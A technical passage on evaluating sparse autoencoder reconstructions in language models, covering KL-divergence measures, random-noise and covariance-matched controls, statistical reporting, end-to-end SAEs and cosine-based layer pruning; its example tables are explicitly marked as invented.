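The KL score introduced earlier measures KL relative to the KL from deletion. *SAEBench* uses such a score for models with random weights, where loss recovered is not meaningful, but its formula puts the perturbed distribution first. Ognev and colleagues put the original distribution first and report the mean KL without normalizing it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers deleting a representation by replacing it with the mean activation rather than zeros. The mean already contains whatever is common to most tokens, so a reconstruction gets credit only for information specific to the token.

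Deleting the representation sets the bottom of the scale. To find out whether an error is unusually harmful for its size, a researcher needs to compare it with a control perturbation of similar size, applied at the same layer and positions in the same text.

### Layer, positions and text

KL values from different layers are hard to compare, because the activation vectors differ in length and a change made at a later layer passes through fewer layers before the output. It is safest to test every layer, or to choose one before seeing the results.

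The number of positions altered can affect which of two perturbations looks less harmful. Suppose an attention head averages 100 earlier positions with equal weights. If each position has an independent random error of length r, the average error has a length of about r/10, compared with r if every position has the same error. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the independent errors would contribute about a hundredth as much KL through this head. Reconstruction errors can be similar from token to token, because an SAE may miss the same feature each time. Fresh noise at every position could therefore look harmless only because it averages out.

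Altering one position per passage removes this difference, but altering all positions is closer to how a researcher would use the reconstructions. The two tests measure different things, so researchers should report which one they used.

Some token positions need separate scores. *Breaking the Block* reports KL for special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat, separately from the overall KL. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and drops the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Its results therefore describe errors at later positions and may overstate the errors on short prompts.

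The test text should resemble the text that the conclusion covers, and none of it should have been used to train the SAE or tune the perturbation. Repeating a test on other kinds of text takes little extra work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used five-token snippets of web text for their main experiments, then repeated them with English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and program code.

### Gurnee's comparison with random noise

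In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like random noise. The test used publicly released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and 16,000 passages of 128 tokens (about 2 million tokens). Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and recorded KL(P‖Q). The control moved each activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction. The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the noise, depending on the layer, whereas the two KLs would be about equal if only the size of the error mattered. The reconstructions also raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much.

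Gurnee then tested two simple explanations for the gap. One was shrinkage, since SAE reconstructions are often shorter than the original vector x. A norm-only control kept the direction of x but gave it the reconstruction's length. Gurnee concluded from the comparison that shrinkage did not cause the gap.

The other explanation was the averaging effect described above. To test it, Gurnee altered only position 32 of each passage and tracked the KL over the next 16 positions. All KLs were lower, but at position 32 the reconstructions still produced more than twice the KL that the noise did. The same was true at position 33, except for substitutions at layer 11, after which the model does almost no computation that could carry a change to later positions. Correlated errors may add to the gap, but they can't fully explain it.

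The gap varied greatly between tokens. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at layer 6 and compared their KLs with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions had KLs near the average of the random draws, but many others had far higher ones. Over the full sample, the whole distribution of KL was higher for reconstructions, so the difference in means was not due to a few outliers. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

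Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing the squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful. But a high KL could also be a sign that the SAE has found the right features. Random noise spreads thinly over the directions that later layers use, whereas an SAE that finds the right directions but misjudges their strengths concentrates all its error in a few directions that matter. Gurnee objected that if this were the explanation, reconstructions should always have a much higher KL than the random draws, and many did not.

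### A stricter baseline

The random vectors were a weak baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, so much of its length lies in directions where activations hardly vary. Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried to correct for this by generating random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones, then perturbing x towards such a random target t.

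Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in that control. Let D be the distance from x to t. Moving x a distance α towards t gives

x′ = x + α(t − x)/D = (1 − α/D)x + (α/D)t

Moving an activation x toward t adds some of t and removes some of x. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where the typical distance between them is 81.6, a step of 20 removes about a quarter of x. Part of the KL therefore comes from deleting information about the current text. An SAE's error or a dictionary direction need not contain −x, so comparing its KL with the KL from this perturbation is unfair.

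Their replacement is the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, scaled to the required length. Adding it to x does not remove any of x. They call it a "mixture" because, if activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations is a combination of those directions. They built one version from real activations and another from covariance-matched random ones.

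Directions containing −x changed the output more than mixtures did, whichever kind of activation they used. Without −x, real and covariance-matched activations gave almost the same KL. Removing x therefore probably explains most of Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that real targets have a stronger effect than random ones.

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's test. Isotropic noise again gave a much lower KL than the reconstructions, but mixtures of equal length generally gave a KL close to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, mixtures and reconstructions had nearly equal KLs for SAEs across a range of sparsity levels. The match was worse at some other layers, and they did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later said that the effect disappears with the new baseline, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

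The two results can both be correct. SAE errors change the model's output more than noise that doesn't match the structure of the data, and about as much as ordinary differences between activations. The second result weakens the case that SAEs fail in an unusual way. It doesn't make the reconstructions more faithful, because the KL from substituting them is the same whichever control is used.

The choice of control also changed what Lee and Heimersheim could conclude from adding dictionary directions that were inactive in the passage. All of these directions affected the output more than isotropic noise did, which would suggest that SAEs find the model's "levers". Compared with covariance-matched mixtures, however, some had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. Directions from SAEs that used fewer of them per token had larger effects.

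### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly addressed related questions and have not repeated Gurnee's comparison, so we can't assume the 2.2 to 4.5 range applies to those models.

Engels and colleagues come closest, with SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error and split the error into the part the map predicts and the remainder. Each part raised the loss in proportion to its size when they put it into the model. They also found that large SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones. So the errors are systematic, as Gurnee suspected, but the experiment has no random control, so it can't show whether the errors are unusually harmful.

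Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested Gemma-2-9B with a control much like the mixture. They averaged the differences within 30 random pairs of activations and used the result as a direction. This "random-difference" direction has the covariance of real activations but no shared concept. They measured the exponent k introduced earlier, which exceeds 2 if a model responds more strongly to single directions than to mixtures of them. It averaged 2.28 for the most active SAE directions (95 per cent interval 2.14 to 2.47) and 2.05 for random differences (2.00 to 2.10). SAE directions therefore remain somewhat special even when compared with a strict control. This result applies only to the directions in the dictionary, not to the reconstruction errors.

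Covariance matching also has limits in newer models. Finlayson and colleagues drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, then measured how much a block of layers lengthened or shortened each vector. At the best layer, this measure ranked a real activation above a synthetic one 96.5 per cent of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7 per cent in OLMo 3 7B. Later layers can evidently respond differently to real and synthetic activations even when their means and covariances match. Differences between real activations are the safer choice when enough are available.

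### Which control answers which question

| Control | Construction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Norm only | Rescale x to the length of x′ | How much of the effect comes from the change in length? |
| Isotropic noise at equal distance | Move x the same distance in a random direction | Does the direction of the change matter at all? |
| Equal cosine and length | Rotate x by the same angle towards a random direction, then match the length of x′ | Does the direction matter once angle and length are equal? |
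| Covariance-matched noise | Draw a direction that varies as activations do | Is the change worse than noise with the shape of the data? |
| Difference of two real activations | Subtract one from another and rescale | Is the change worse than a natural difference of equal size? |
| Effect-matched noise | Scale noise until it disturbs the output equally | Does the change do something specific, beyond general disruption? |

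Equal distance and equal cosine are different requirements. Suppose a reconstruction has 0.9 times the length of x and a cosine of 0.95 with it. Its distance from x is then 0.316 times the length of x. Isotropic noise of that size is almost perpendicular to x, so it produces a vector 1.05 times as long as x. The control has lengthened the activation where the SAE shortened it. The following construction matches the length ratio r and the cosine c, and therefore also the distance:

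x′ = r‖x‖ · ( c·x̂ + √(1 − c²)·u )

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one and u is a random unit vector perpendicular to x.

*Latent Undertow* (2026), which studies how typing errors affect activations, reports angles instead of cosines because cosines near 1 understate displacement. In three models, a typing error rotated the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, compared with 34.6 degrees between different prompts. A perturbation that rotates an activation by 40 degrees is therefore within the range that ordinary text can cause.

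Covariance-matched noise needs only a single draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. This gives the same distribution of directions as subtracting one generated activation from another, because their means cancel. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, one direction holds 99.9 per cent of the variance, so nearly all of the noise would point along that direction and the control would test little else. Leaving out tokens with massive activations, or the dominant direction itself, avoids this.

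Isotropic noise is still a useful control for supporting modest claims. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tried to repair 72 failures on altered prompts by moving each activation halfway towards its value on the unaltered prompt, which rescued 51.4 per cent of them. Random steps of equal length rescued 2.8 per cent, and random steps perpendicular to the correction rescued 1.6 per cent. Each control used eight draws per case, with lengths matched to within 0.1 per cent. Direction clearly matters here, but the paper points out a confound: the correction is also the shortest route to the unaltered activation, so any other step of equal length ends further from it.

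Removing an SAE direction calls for another comparison, such as removing a random direction that is active on the same token. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice errors in Gemma 3, the random directions did not exactly match the chosen ones in activation frequency or edit size. The study therefore also adjusts its results for the size of the perturbation. Without this adjustment, a direction could seem important only because it was strongly active.

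Someone comparing SAE training methods also needs a control for the method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. Freezing either the encoder or the decoder, which holds the dictionary directions, made KL and loss only modestly worse. SAEs whose random decoder directions could move only slightly during training matched fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. A low KL is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

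### Matching the effect on the output

A steering vector may change a model's behaviour simply by disrupting the model. Noise of equal length is a poor control for this because it usually disrupts the model less. Ferrara used a better-matched control for two models in a study of whether language models can report that someone has altered their activations. Ferrara measured the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence that the intervention caused, then adjusted the strength of a random direction until it caused about as much. If the model reported the intervention more often than the matched noise, general disruption could not explain the difference.

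When noise is meant to match an intervention's divergence, the match has to be checked. Ferrara's noise reached a divergence of 0.231 in Qwen2.5-7B, close to the target of 0.234. In Mistral-7B it reached 0.080 against a target of 0.057, so the control was about 40 per cent more disruptive than the intervention. The other six models had only controls of fixed length.

Effect-matched noise can't show whether a perturbation has a high KL, because the researcher has set the two divergences equal. The comparison needs a different outcome, such as how often the text mentions the steered topic or how many answers are ungrammatical. Perturbations with equal mean divergence can also differ across positions, for example when noise changes every position a little and steering changes a few positions completely. Comparing a high percentile as well as the mean would reveal this difference.

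The noise strength needed to match the reconstruction error's KL is also informative. If KL grows with the square of the distance, Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 mean that isotropic noise would have to be about 1.5 and 2.1 times as long as the reconstruction error to produce the same KL. This conversion is rough because KL departs from the square law for larger changes.

### Means, medians and percentiles

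KL has a long upper tail, so few positions have a KL near the mean. If 99 positions have a KL of 0.01 nats and one has a KL of 5, the mean is 0.06 and the median is 0.01. The mean is the right figure for total damage, while the median describes a typical position. A high percentile, such as the 99th or the 99.9th that Gurnee reported, describes the failures a reader of the output would be most likely to notice.

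Lee and Heimersheim used means because they assumed that functionally important directions have a larger effect on average. They warned that the individual curves were less clear-cut than the averages. A histogram or three percentiles would show how the individual curves vary, with little extra work.

The perturbation and its control should use the same positions so that their effects can be compared at each one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took medians over 30 inputs because the size of the response differed greatly between inputs. Most of that variation affected all directions alike and cancelled when they compared two directions on the same input. They also counted the inputs on which the concept direction had a larger effect than the random baseline, and found that it did on at least 63 per cent of them at every angle. This count is a useful supplement to an average, which doesn't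 show how many inputs had the opposite result. Here, that could be over a third.

Ranking tokens by mean KL can mislead. Gurnee listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap between reconstruction and noise, and many seemed rare, although frequency and gap were practically uncorrelated across all tokens. An average over five occurrences is so noisy that rare tokens fill both the top and bottom of any such ranking. Requiring well over five occurrences per token, or reporting an interval with each average, would guard against this.

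### Correlated tokens and repeated runs

Two million tokens are not two million independent observations. Tokens in one passage share a topic, a style and, when all positions are altered, the same accumulated errors. If KLs within a passage have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of tokens per passage. With passages of 128 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 7.35. Two million tokens would then be worth about 280,000 independent ones, and a naive standard error would be 2.7 times too small.

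A clustered bootstrap resamples whole documents, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ. The researcher draws as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, and recomputes the mean, the median or the ratio to the control from all their tokens. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Passages from the same web page should stay together. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* resampled by item and found that the correction raised the right answer's margin by 2.14 more than random steps did, with an interval from 1.73 to 2.59.

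A bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when the sample contains no variation. Ferrara trained one model to report interventions, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Every resample was also free of errors, so the bootstrap interval had zero width. With no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3 per cent for each set of 100 runs. If no document in a sample exceeds a KL threshold, the same limit applies to the true proportion of documents that do.

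Resampling documents leaves out other sources of chance. Random controls need several draws per position, and SAEs need several training runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two single-run scores that chance would rarely produce:

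2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.776 comes from the t distribution for five runs at the 95 per cent level. On one test of whether removing SAE directions also removes an unwanted association, the scores had a mean of 0.351 and a standard deviation s of 0.022, so two SAEs must differ by at least 0.086 for a single run of each to distinguish them. Chanin also trained four SAE variants from three seeds each. On several benchmark scores, a different variant scored best for each seed. Reconstruction error separated SAEs most clearly, so the instability comes mainly from the more elaborate tests. These figures don't cover KL, but the same procedure would work for it.

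The unperturbed repeat run that measures rounding differences also gives the floor for KL. It works best as a sham run, where the code intercepts the activation and writes it back unchanged, because an unexpectedly large KL can then reveal a mistake in the code. Subtracting this floor from the perturbed run's KL does not validly correct it, because KLs do not simply add up. If a perturbation's KL is only two or three times the floor, its effect is better described as unresolved.

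### Setting a tolerance in advance

A researcher who wants to say that a reconstruction preserves the predictions must state how much change is acceptable. A significance test isn't enough, because a small sample can miss a large effect and a negligible effect can be significant in a large sample. For example, Ferrara pooled 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, and the interval for the models' ability to tell them apart excluded zero. But the models' reports ranked the altered run higher only 50.07 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

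An equivalence test handles both cases by checking whether the data exclude every effect larger than the tolerance. For a mean KL, the test passes if the upper end of the interval lies below the tolerance. Ferrara instead reported the smallest tolerance that the data would support, an advantage of less than 0.15 percentage points over guessing, which readers can compare with their own limit.

The tolerance should depend on how the results will be used. If at most 5 per cent of sampled tokens may change, Pinsker's inequality shows that a mean KL of 0.005 nats is low enough. A limit on the largest KL in the sample is a bad choice, because the maximum tends to rise as the sample grows. Ferrara's software had a similar check that compared the largest of a set of random results with a fixed limit of 0.1. In one model the largest value was 0.125 after 5 random trials and 0.229 after 200, so running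 more trials made failure more likely. Ferrara reported the failed check and used a percentile instead.

Fixing criteria in advance matters only if the failures are also published. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' arithmetic, fixed its predictions for five models before testing them. It reported that 23 of the 29 predictions were confirmed, five were near misses, and one was an outright miss. Four of the near misses were for Gemma, which the study scored at the sites it had chosen in advance, even though other sites turned out to be better.

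Sometimes a criterion doesn't work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used random directions to set a single threshold for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it almost at once. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair and recorded the change, so readers can judge whether the change could have favoured the result.

### A reporting template

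All entries and numbers in the two tables below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Residual stream after layer 12 of 24 |
| Positions | All altered together, except the first of each passage |
| Text | 2,000 held-out web pages, one 256-token passage from each; 510,000 scored positions |
| Perturbation | SAE reconstruction; median distance 0.31 times the length of x |
| Controls | Isotropic noise and real differences, each at equal distance, five draws per position |
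| Measure | KL(P‖Q) in nats per token, full vocabulary, temperature 1, softmax and sum in 32-bit precision |
| Intervals | 95 per cent, from 2,000 resamples of whole pages |
| Tolerance, fixed before the run | Mean KL below 0.05 nats |

| Perturbed run | Mean KL (interval) | Median | 99th percentile | Positions above 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.0004 (0.0004–0.0004) | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0% |
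| Isotropic noise | 0.020 (0.019–0.021) | 0.009 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Real differences | 0.056 (0.053–0.059) | 0.024 | 0.49 | 14% |
| Reconstruction | 0.068 (0.064–0.072) | 0.023 | 0.71 | 16% |
| Mean ablation | 2.7 (2.6–2.8) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 100% |

In this invented case, the reconstruction fails its tolerance because the lower end of its interval is above 0.05 nats. Its mean KL is 3.4 times that of isotropic noise but only 1.2 times that of real differences. The medians for the reconstruction and the real differences are almost equal, and most of the gap between their means comes from the upper tail, so the next step would be to look at the positions with the highest KL. Readers given only the mean and the isotropic control would have suspected a general fault in the SAE.

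## Whether a faithful activation predicts preserved behaviour

A small enough error in an activation always produces a small change in the prediction. Under the quadratic approximation, an error of length r gives a KL of at most ½gr², where g is the largest eigenvalue of G, the matrix that weights each direction by its effect on the output. Real reconstruction errors are rarely small enough for this limit to be useful, and finding g for every token takes a lot of compute. Researchers who report cosine similarity or variance explained therefore assume only that the reconstruction with the smaller error will change the output less. This assumption tends to hold for reconstructions made by one method at one layer, but it often fails when the method, layer or model differs. It can also fail on a particular task even when the average KL is low.

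### Where the ordering holds

If two sets of errors point in similar directions and differ only in length, then under the approximation, KL is proportional to the squared length. SAEs of one type at one layer nearly meet this condition, because a stricter sparsity limit mostly makes the same kind of error larger.

Results in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also suggest that larger reconstruction errors raise the next-token loss more. Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs, which minimize squared error, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Using fewer directions per token generally leaves a larger error. At layer 6, an SAE that used 69 directions per token raised the loss by 0.144 nats, and one that used 43 raised it by 0.228. At layer 2, an SAE that used 74 directions raised the loss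 by 0.016 nats, and one that used 18 raised it by 0.101. Engels and colleagues also found that SAE errors in newer models raised the loss in proportion to the size of the error.

These figures don't apply across layers or models. With 69 to 75 directions per token, the loss rose by 0.016 nats at layer 2, 0.144 at layer 6 and 0.202 at layer 10. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B even raised the loss more than their SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, though they left much less variance unexplained.

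A shorter error guarantees a smaller effect only if it is short enough to offset any difference in direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a KL up to about 70 times larger in the most responsive direction than in the least responsive one. If the same range applied to reconstruction errors, one error would have to be about eight times (the square root of 70) shorter than another to be sure of a lower KL, which is the difference between explaining 93 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. Most errors spread over many directions, so the typical discrepancy is smaller. Gurnee's SAE errors, for example, had 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL of random noise of equal length. But even a factor of 2.2 is enough to reverse the ranking of two reconstructions that explain 90 and 95 per cent of the variance.

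### Equal error, different information

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* includes a two-dimensional example in which two reconstructions have the same error but preserve different information. The measure of information is a linear readout, or probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that someone has fitted to predict a target, such as whether a text is in French. The fitting method is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If the matrix X has one activation per row and the vector y has the n target values, the probe's predictions are K_X y, with

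K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To score a reconstruction, the study fits a second probe to the reconstructed activations and measures the squared distance between the two sets of predictions.

Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A changes only the first, to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both reconstructions have a total squared error of 0.25 and explain 75 per cent of the variance. Their cosine similarity is exactly 1 on each token, because only the length of an activation has changed.

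Suppose we fit a probe with λ = 0.5 whose target is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. For an activation of length t along the relevant coordinate, it predicts t²/(t² + 1). From the original activation, it predicts 0.5 for the first token, because the penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. It predicts 0.69 from reconstruction A and 0.5 from reconstruction B. For a probe with the opposite target, the effects of A and B are swapped. Each reconstruction therefore preserves the readout that the other distorts, but no score computed from the lengths and angles of the errors could distinguish them.

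The same thing can happen to a next-token prediction. Suppose the later layers produce logits for only two words, and one logit exceeds the other by twice the first coordinate. On the first token, reconstruction A raises this difference from 2 to 3, which gives a KL of 0.041 nats. Reconstruction B gives a KL of zero on both tokens.

A reconstruction can preserve a probe's accuracy and still change the model's behaviour, because the researcher refits the probe to the reconstruction but leaves the model's later layers as they were. For example, a reconstruction might swap the two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and vice versa. A refitted probe predicts exactly what it did before, but the later layers still take the first coordinate, which is now 0 for the first token, and the KL there is 0.33 nats. Any rotation of the activation space likewise preserves a refitted probe's predictions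 but can change the model's output. The method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* therefore keeps squared error in its training objective and adds readout distortion as a second term.

### A test at matched error

The same study applied this objective to the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. It trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. Each SAE had 16,384 directions, with about 32 active per token. One SAE in each pair minimized squared error alone, and the other minimized squared error plus a weighted readout distortion term. Both started from the same random initialization and received the same tokens in the same order. The study had already used separate, shorter runs to choose the weight of the distortion term. It took the smallest value that cut distortion by at least 10 per cent while keeping squared error within 1 per cent of the ordinary SAE's.

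On held-out text, the modified SAEs had 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less readout distortion than their partners and 0.06 to 0.31 per cent less squared error. The improvement was an average over many possible targets. For random targets, 67 to 69 per cent of the readouts were clearly better preserved, 9 to 10 per cent were clearly worse, and the rest were too close to separate. Random targets don't correspond to concepts a person would recognize, but the result confirms that two SAEs with almost identical errors can differ in what they preserve.

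The study then put the reconstructions into the model. It had set a tolerance in advance that the modified SAE's KL could be at most 1 per cent higher than its partner's, even at the upper end of a 95 per cent interval. All three pairs passed easily, because the modified SAE's KL was 1 to 3 per cent lower. This gives some support to squared error as a predictor, because SAEs with nearly equal errors had nearly equal KLs. But the small differences in error did not predict the size of the differences in KL. The pair with the smallest difference in error had more than twice the KL improvement of another pair whose difference in error was twice as large.

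The modified SAEs did worse on indirect-object identification, the choice between names such as "Mary" and "John". GPT-2 small was right on 99.7 per cent of the 2,048 prompts. In all three pairs, it was right less often with the modified SAE's reconstructions than with the ordinary SAE's. The differences were 2.4, 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points, and the interval for each excluded zero.

The modified SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones on squared error, readout distortion and average KL, but did worse on the task. Averaging KL over web text can easily hide this kind of failure. If a choice between two names comes up at one token in 2,000, an extra KL of 0.5 nats at each of those tokens raises the average by only 0.00025 nats. Readout distortion has a similar weakness because it averages over targets, few of which may involve names.

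The accuracy losses are small and come from three pairs at one layer of one small model. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, although the difference had the same sign in all three. A related experiment on a single pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M tested whether recognizable concepts had become readable from only five SAE directions. The modified SAE scored slightly lower on average across 60 families of concepts, so better-preserved readouts did not make its individual directions more useful.

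Zhang (2026), in *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, describes a wider gap between similarity and behaviour in another kind of system. One network generates a vector for every position of a text, and a separate decoder turns all the vectors into words in parallel. Generated vectors could have a high cosine similarity to the ones that BERT, an encoder model, produced for the correct text, while the decoder's output was uncertain or repetitive. This is weak evidence about a language model's own later layers, because they tolerate moderate errors around real activations, whereas this decoder had learned from BERT's exact vectors. The work is also a technical report by one author. But it shows that high similarity can accompany poor output when the network receiving the vectors has not learned to handle errors in them.

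### Large activation error with a small effect

End-to-end SAEs are the reverse case, because they are trained to match the model's output rather than its activations. Braun and colleagues objected that squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. They instead replaced the activation with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the original one, plus a sparsity penalty.

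They recognized that an SAE trained this way might produce vectors that lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers, for instance by using a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. So they trained another version with an extra penalty on the squared error at every later layer. The table compares one SAE of each type at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen to have similar effects on the loss.

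| Training target | Active directions per token | Rise in loss (nats) | Squared error at later layers | Similar directions from another random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 | Low | Yes |
| Output distribution | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much higher | No |
| Output distribution and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | Close to the first row | Yes |

The SAE trained only on the output distribution affects the loss as much as the ordinary SAE and uses 60 per cent fewer directions. It would still rank far below the ordinary SAE on squared error.

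Its large error has two possible explanations. The SAE may have left out variation that the model doesn't use, in which case the error is harmless and the ordinary SAE was wasting capacity. Or it may have made the model reach the same answer by a different computation, in which case its directions are poor evidence of how the model normally works. There is some evidence for both. Braun and colleagues found a direction that matters little to the output, which the ordinary SAE reproduced but the SAE trained on both the output and later activations did not. This supports the first explanation. However, SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different directions when training started from a different random seed, so there must be many sets of directions that can produce nearly the same predictions.

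Training an SAE to match later activations as well as the output retains most of the benefit of training on the output alone. With roughly 40 active directions, loss rose by 0.228 nats for the ordinary SAE, 0.099 for the one trained on the output alone and 0.124 for the one trained on later activations too, which retained about four-fifths of the improvement. The squared error at later layers is therefore a useful check on any reconstruction with a low KL. If that error is large, the low KL is weaker evidence that the model computed its answer in the usual way, though the difference could still lie in directions that don't affect the output.

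Braun and colleagues also considered whether training on a measure makes it less useful as a measure. They argued that optimizing for performance is legitimate because a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. This is a reasonable training goal, but it leaves open what a low KL shows afterwards, since an SAE trained on KL over ordinary text may have reached a low value by any means that worked. Lee and Heimersheim found that KL stayed low along these SAE errors and then rose steeply, which suggests that the fit holds only up to a certain distance. Testing on tasks or text unlike the training data would be more informative than measuring the same KL on held-out text of the same kind.

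### Why a low KL does not imply similar representations

Theory supports this caution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a broad class of models, that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar internal representations. Two models can each come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to the data and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also reports dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

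The proof compares separately trained models, which differ in all their weights. In a perturbation experiment, both runs use the same layers after the altered activation, which constrains x′ much more. If the change comes after the last layer and P and Q are exactly equal, the logits can differ only by a constant. For a typical unembedding matrix, the normalized vectors must then be equal too.

Requiring the output distributions to be nearly equal constrains the activation x′ much less than requiring them to be exactly equal. Changing the logits of unlikely tokens barely affects KL, so x′ can move a long way in directions that affect only those logits. At earlier layers x′ can vary even more, since later layers can cancel a change.

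The paper also defines an alternative to KL and proves that when this distance between distributions is small, the models' representations are similar up to certain invertible linear transformations. In its experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations. The mismatch between output and representation is therefore partly due to measuring output with KL. But a substitution test requires more than similarity up to a linear transformation. In the two-dimensional example, the swapped coordinates are a linear transformation of the originals, yet they gave a KL of 0.33 nats.

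A model's activations can lose information without its average loss changing, as an experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) illustrates. Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from templates, so the facts in each story were known exactly, and added an objective that moved the models' activations towards their own reconstructions. At every strength of this objective tested, a probe could no longer read facts that it had previously read from the activations. Refitting the probe didn't recover them, so the training had removed the information rather than moved it elsewhere in the activations. Perplexity stayed the same throughout.

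### Removing the layers that change the activation least

Some pruning methods use cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove. Removing a layer replaces the activation after it with the activation before it. ShortGPT (Men et al., 2024) scores each layer as one minus the average cosine similarity between these two activations, then removes the layers with the lowest scores. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) measures the angle between the activations before and after a block of several layers, and removes the block with the smallest angle. After a small amount of fine-tuning, some of the pruned models lost little accuracy on question-answering benchmarks even with up to half of their layers removed.

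These results are evidence that cosine similarity can identify layers that matter little for such benchmarks, but they don't show that it measures a layer's effect on the output. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.995, so the layer looks almost redundant. Its effect on the prediction depends on how sensitive the prediction is to changes in that vector's direction.

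Dominant coordinates distort this score, as they do any cosine similarity. If they pass through a layer unchanged, the layer looks redundant however much it changes the others. A ranking of layers by cosine similarity would be easier to trust if it stayed the same after centring the activations and excluding tokens with massive activations.

Adding up the scores for single layers doesn't predict the effect of removing those layers together. If the next layer partly replaces a missing contribution, as Patrawala and colleagues found, removing one layer does less damage than the size of its contribution suggests, but removing both also removes the compensation. Gromov and colleagues' score for whole blocks avoids part of this problem because it measures the combined change. However, it is still computed on the intact model, where the layers after the block receive their normal input.

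Fine-tuning makes the benchmark results harder to interpret as a test of cosine similarity, because the remaining layers can learn to compensate for the missing ones. A good score after fine-tuning means that the model could recover from the removal, but the removal may still have changed the output a great deal at first. Comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and against the removal of other blocks of the same size, separates the initial effect of the removal from the recovery.

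The choice of benchmark matters just as much. A multiple-choice question usually depends on the model's preference among a few tokens at one position. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can take hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. Suppose that removing a block changes the greedy choice at 1 per cent of positions, independently of one another. A one-token answer then stays the same 99 per cent of the time, and a 500-token answer only 0.7 per cent. Many of the changed answers would still be correct, since a good solution can be written in many ways. But one wrong digit can make the rest of a solution wrong, and we can't estimate how often that happens from a multiple-choice score. A layer ranking that works for factual questions therefore needs separate tests on generation and reasoning, without teacher forcing.

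### Reconstructions that pass through words

A natural language autoencoder has two outputs, the description that the verbalizer writes and the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. The usual score for both is how much of the original activation's variance the rebuilt vector explains. This score measures error in the activation directly, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the description is true and whether the model would behave the same way with the rebuilt vector.

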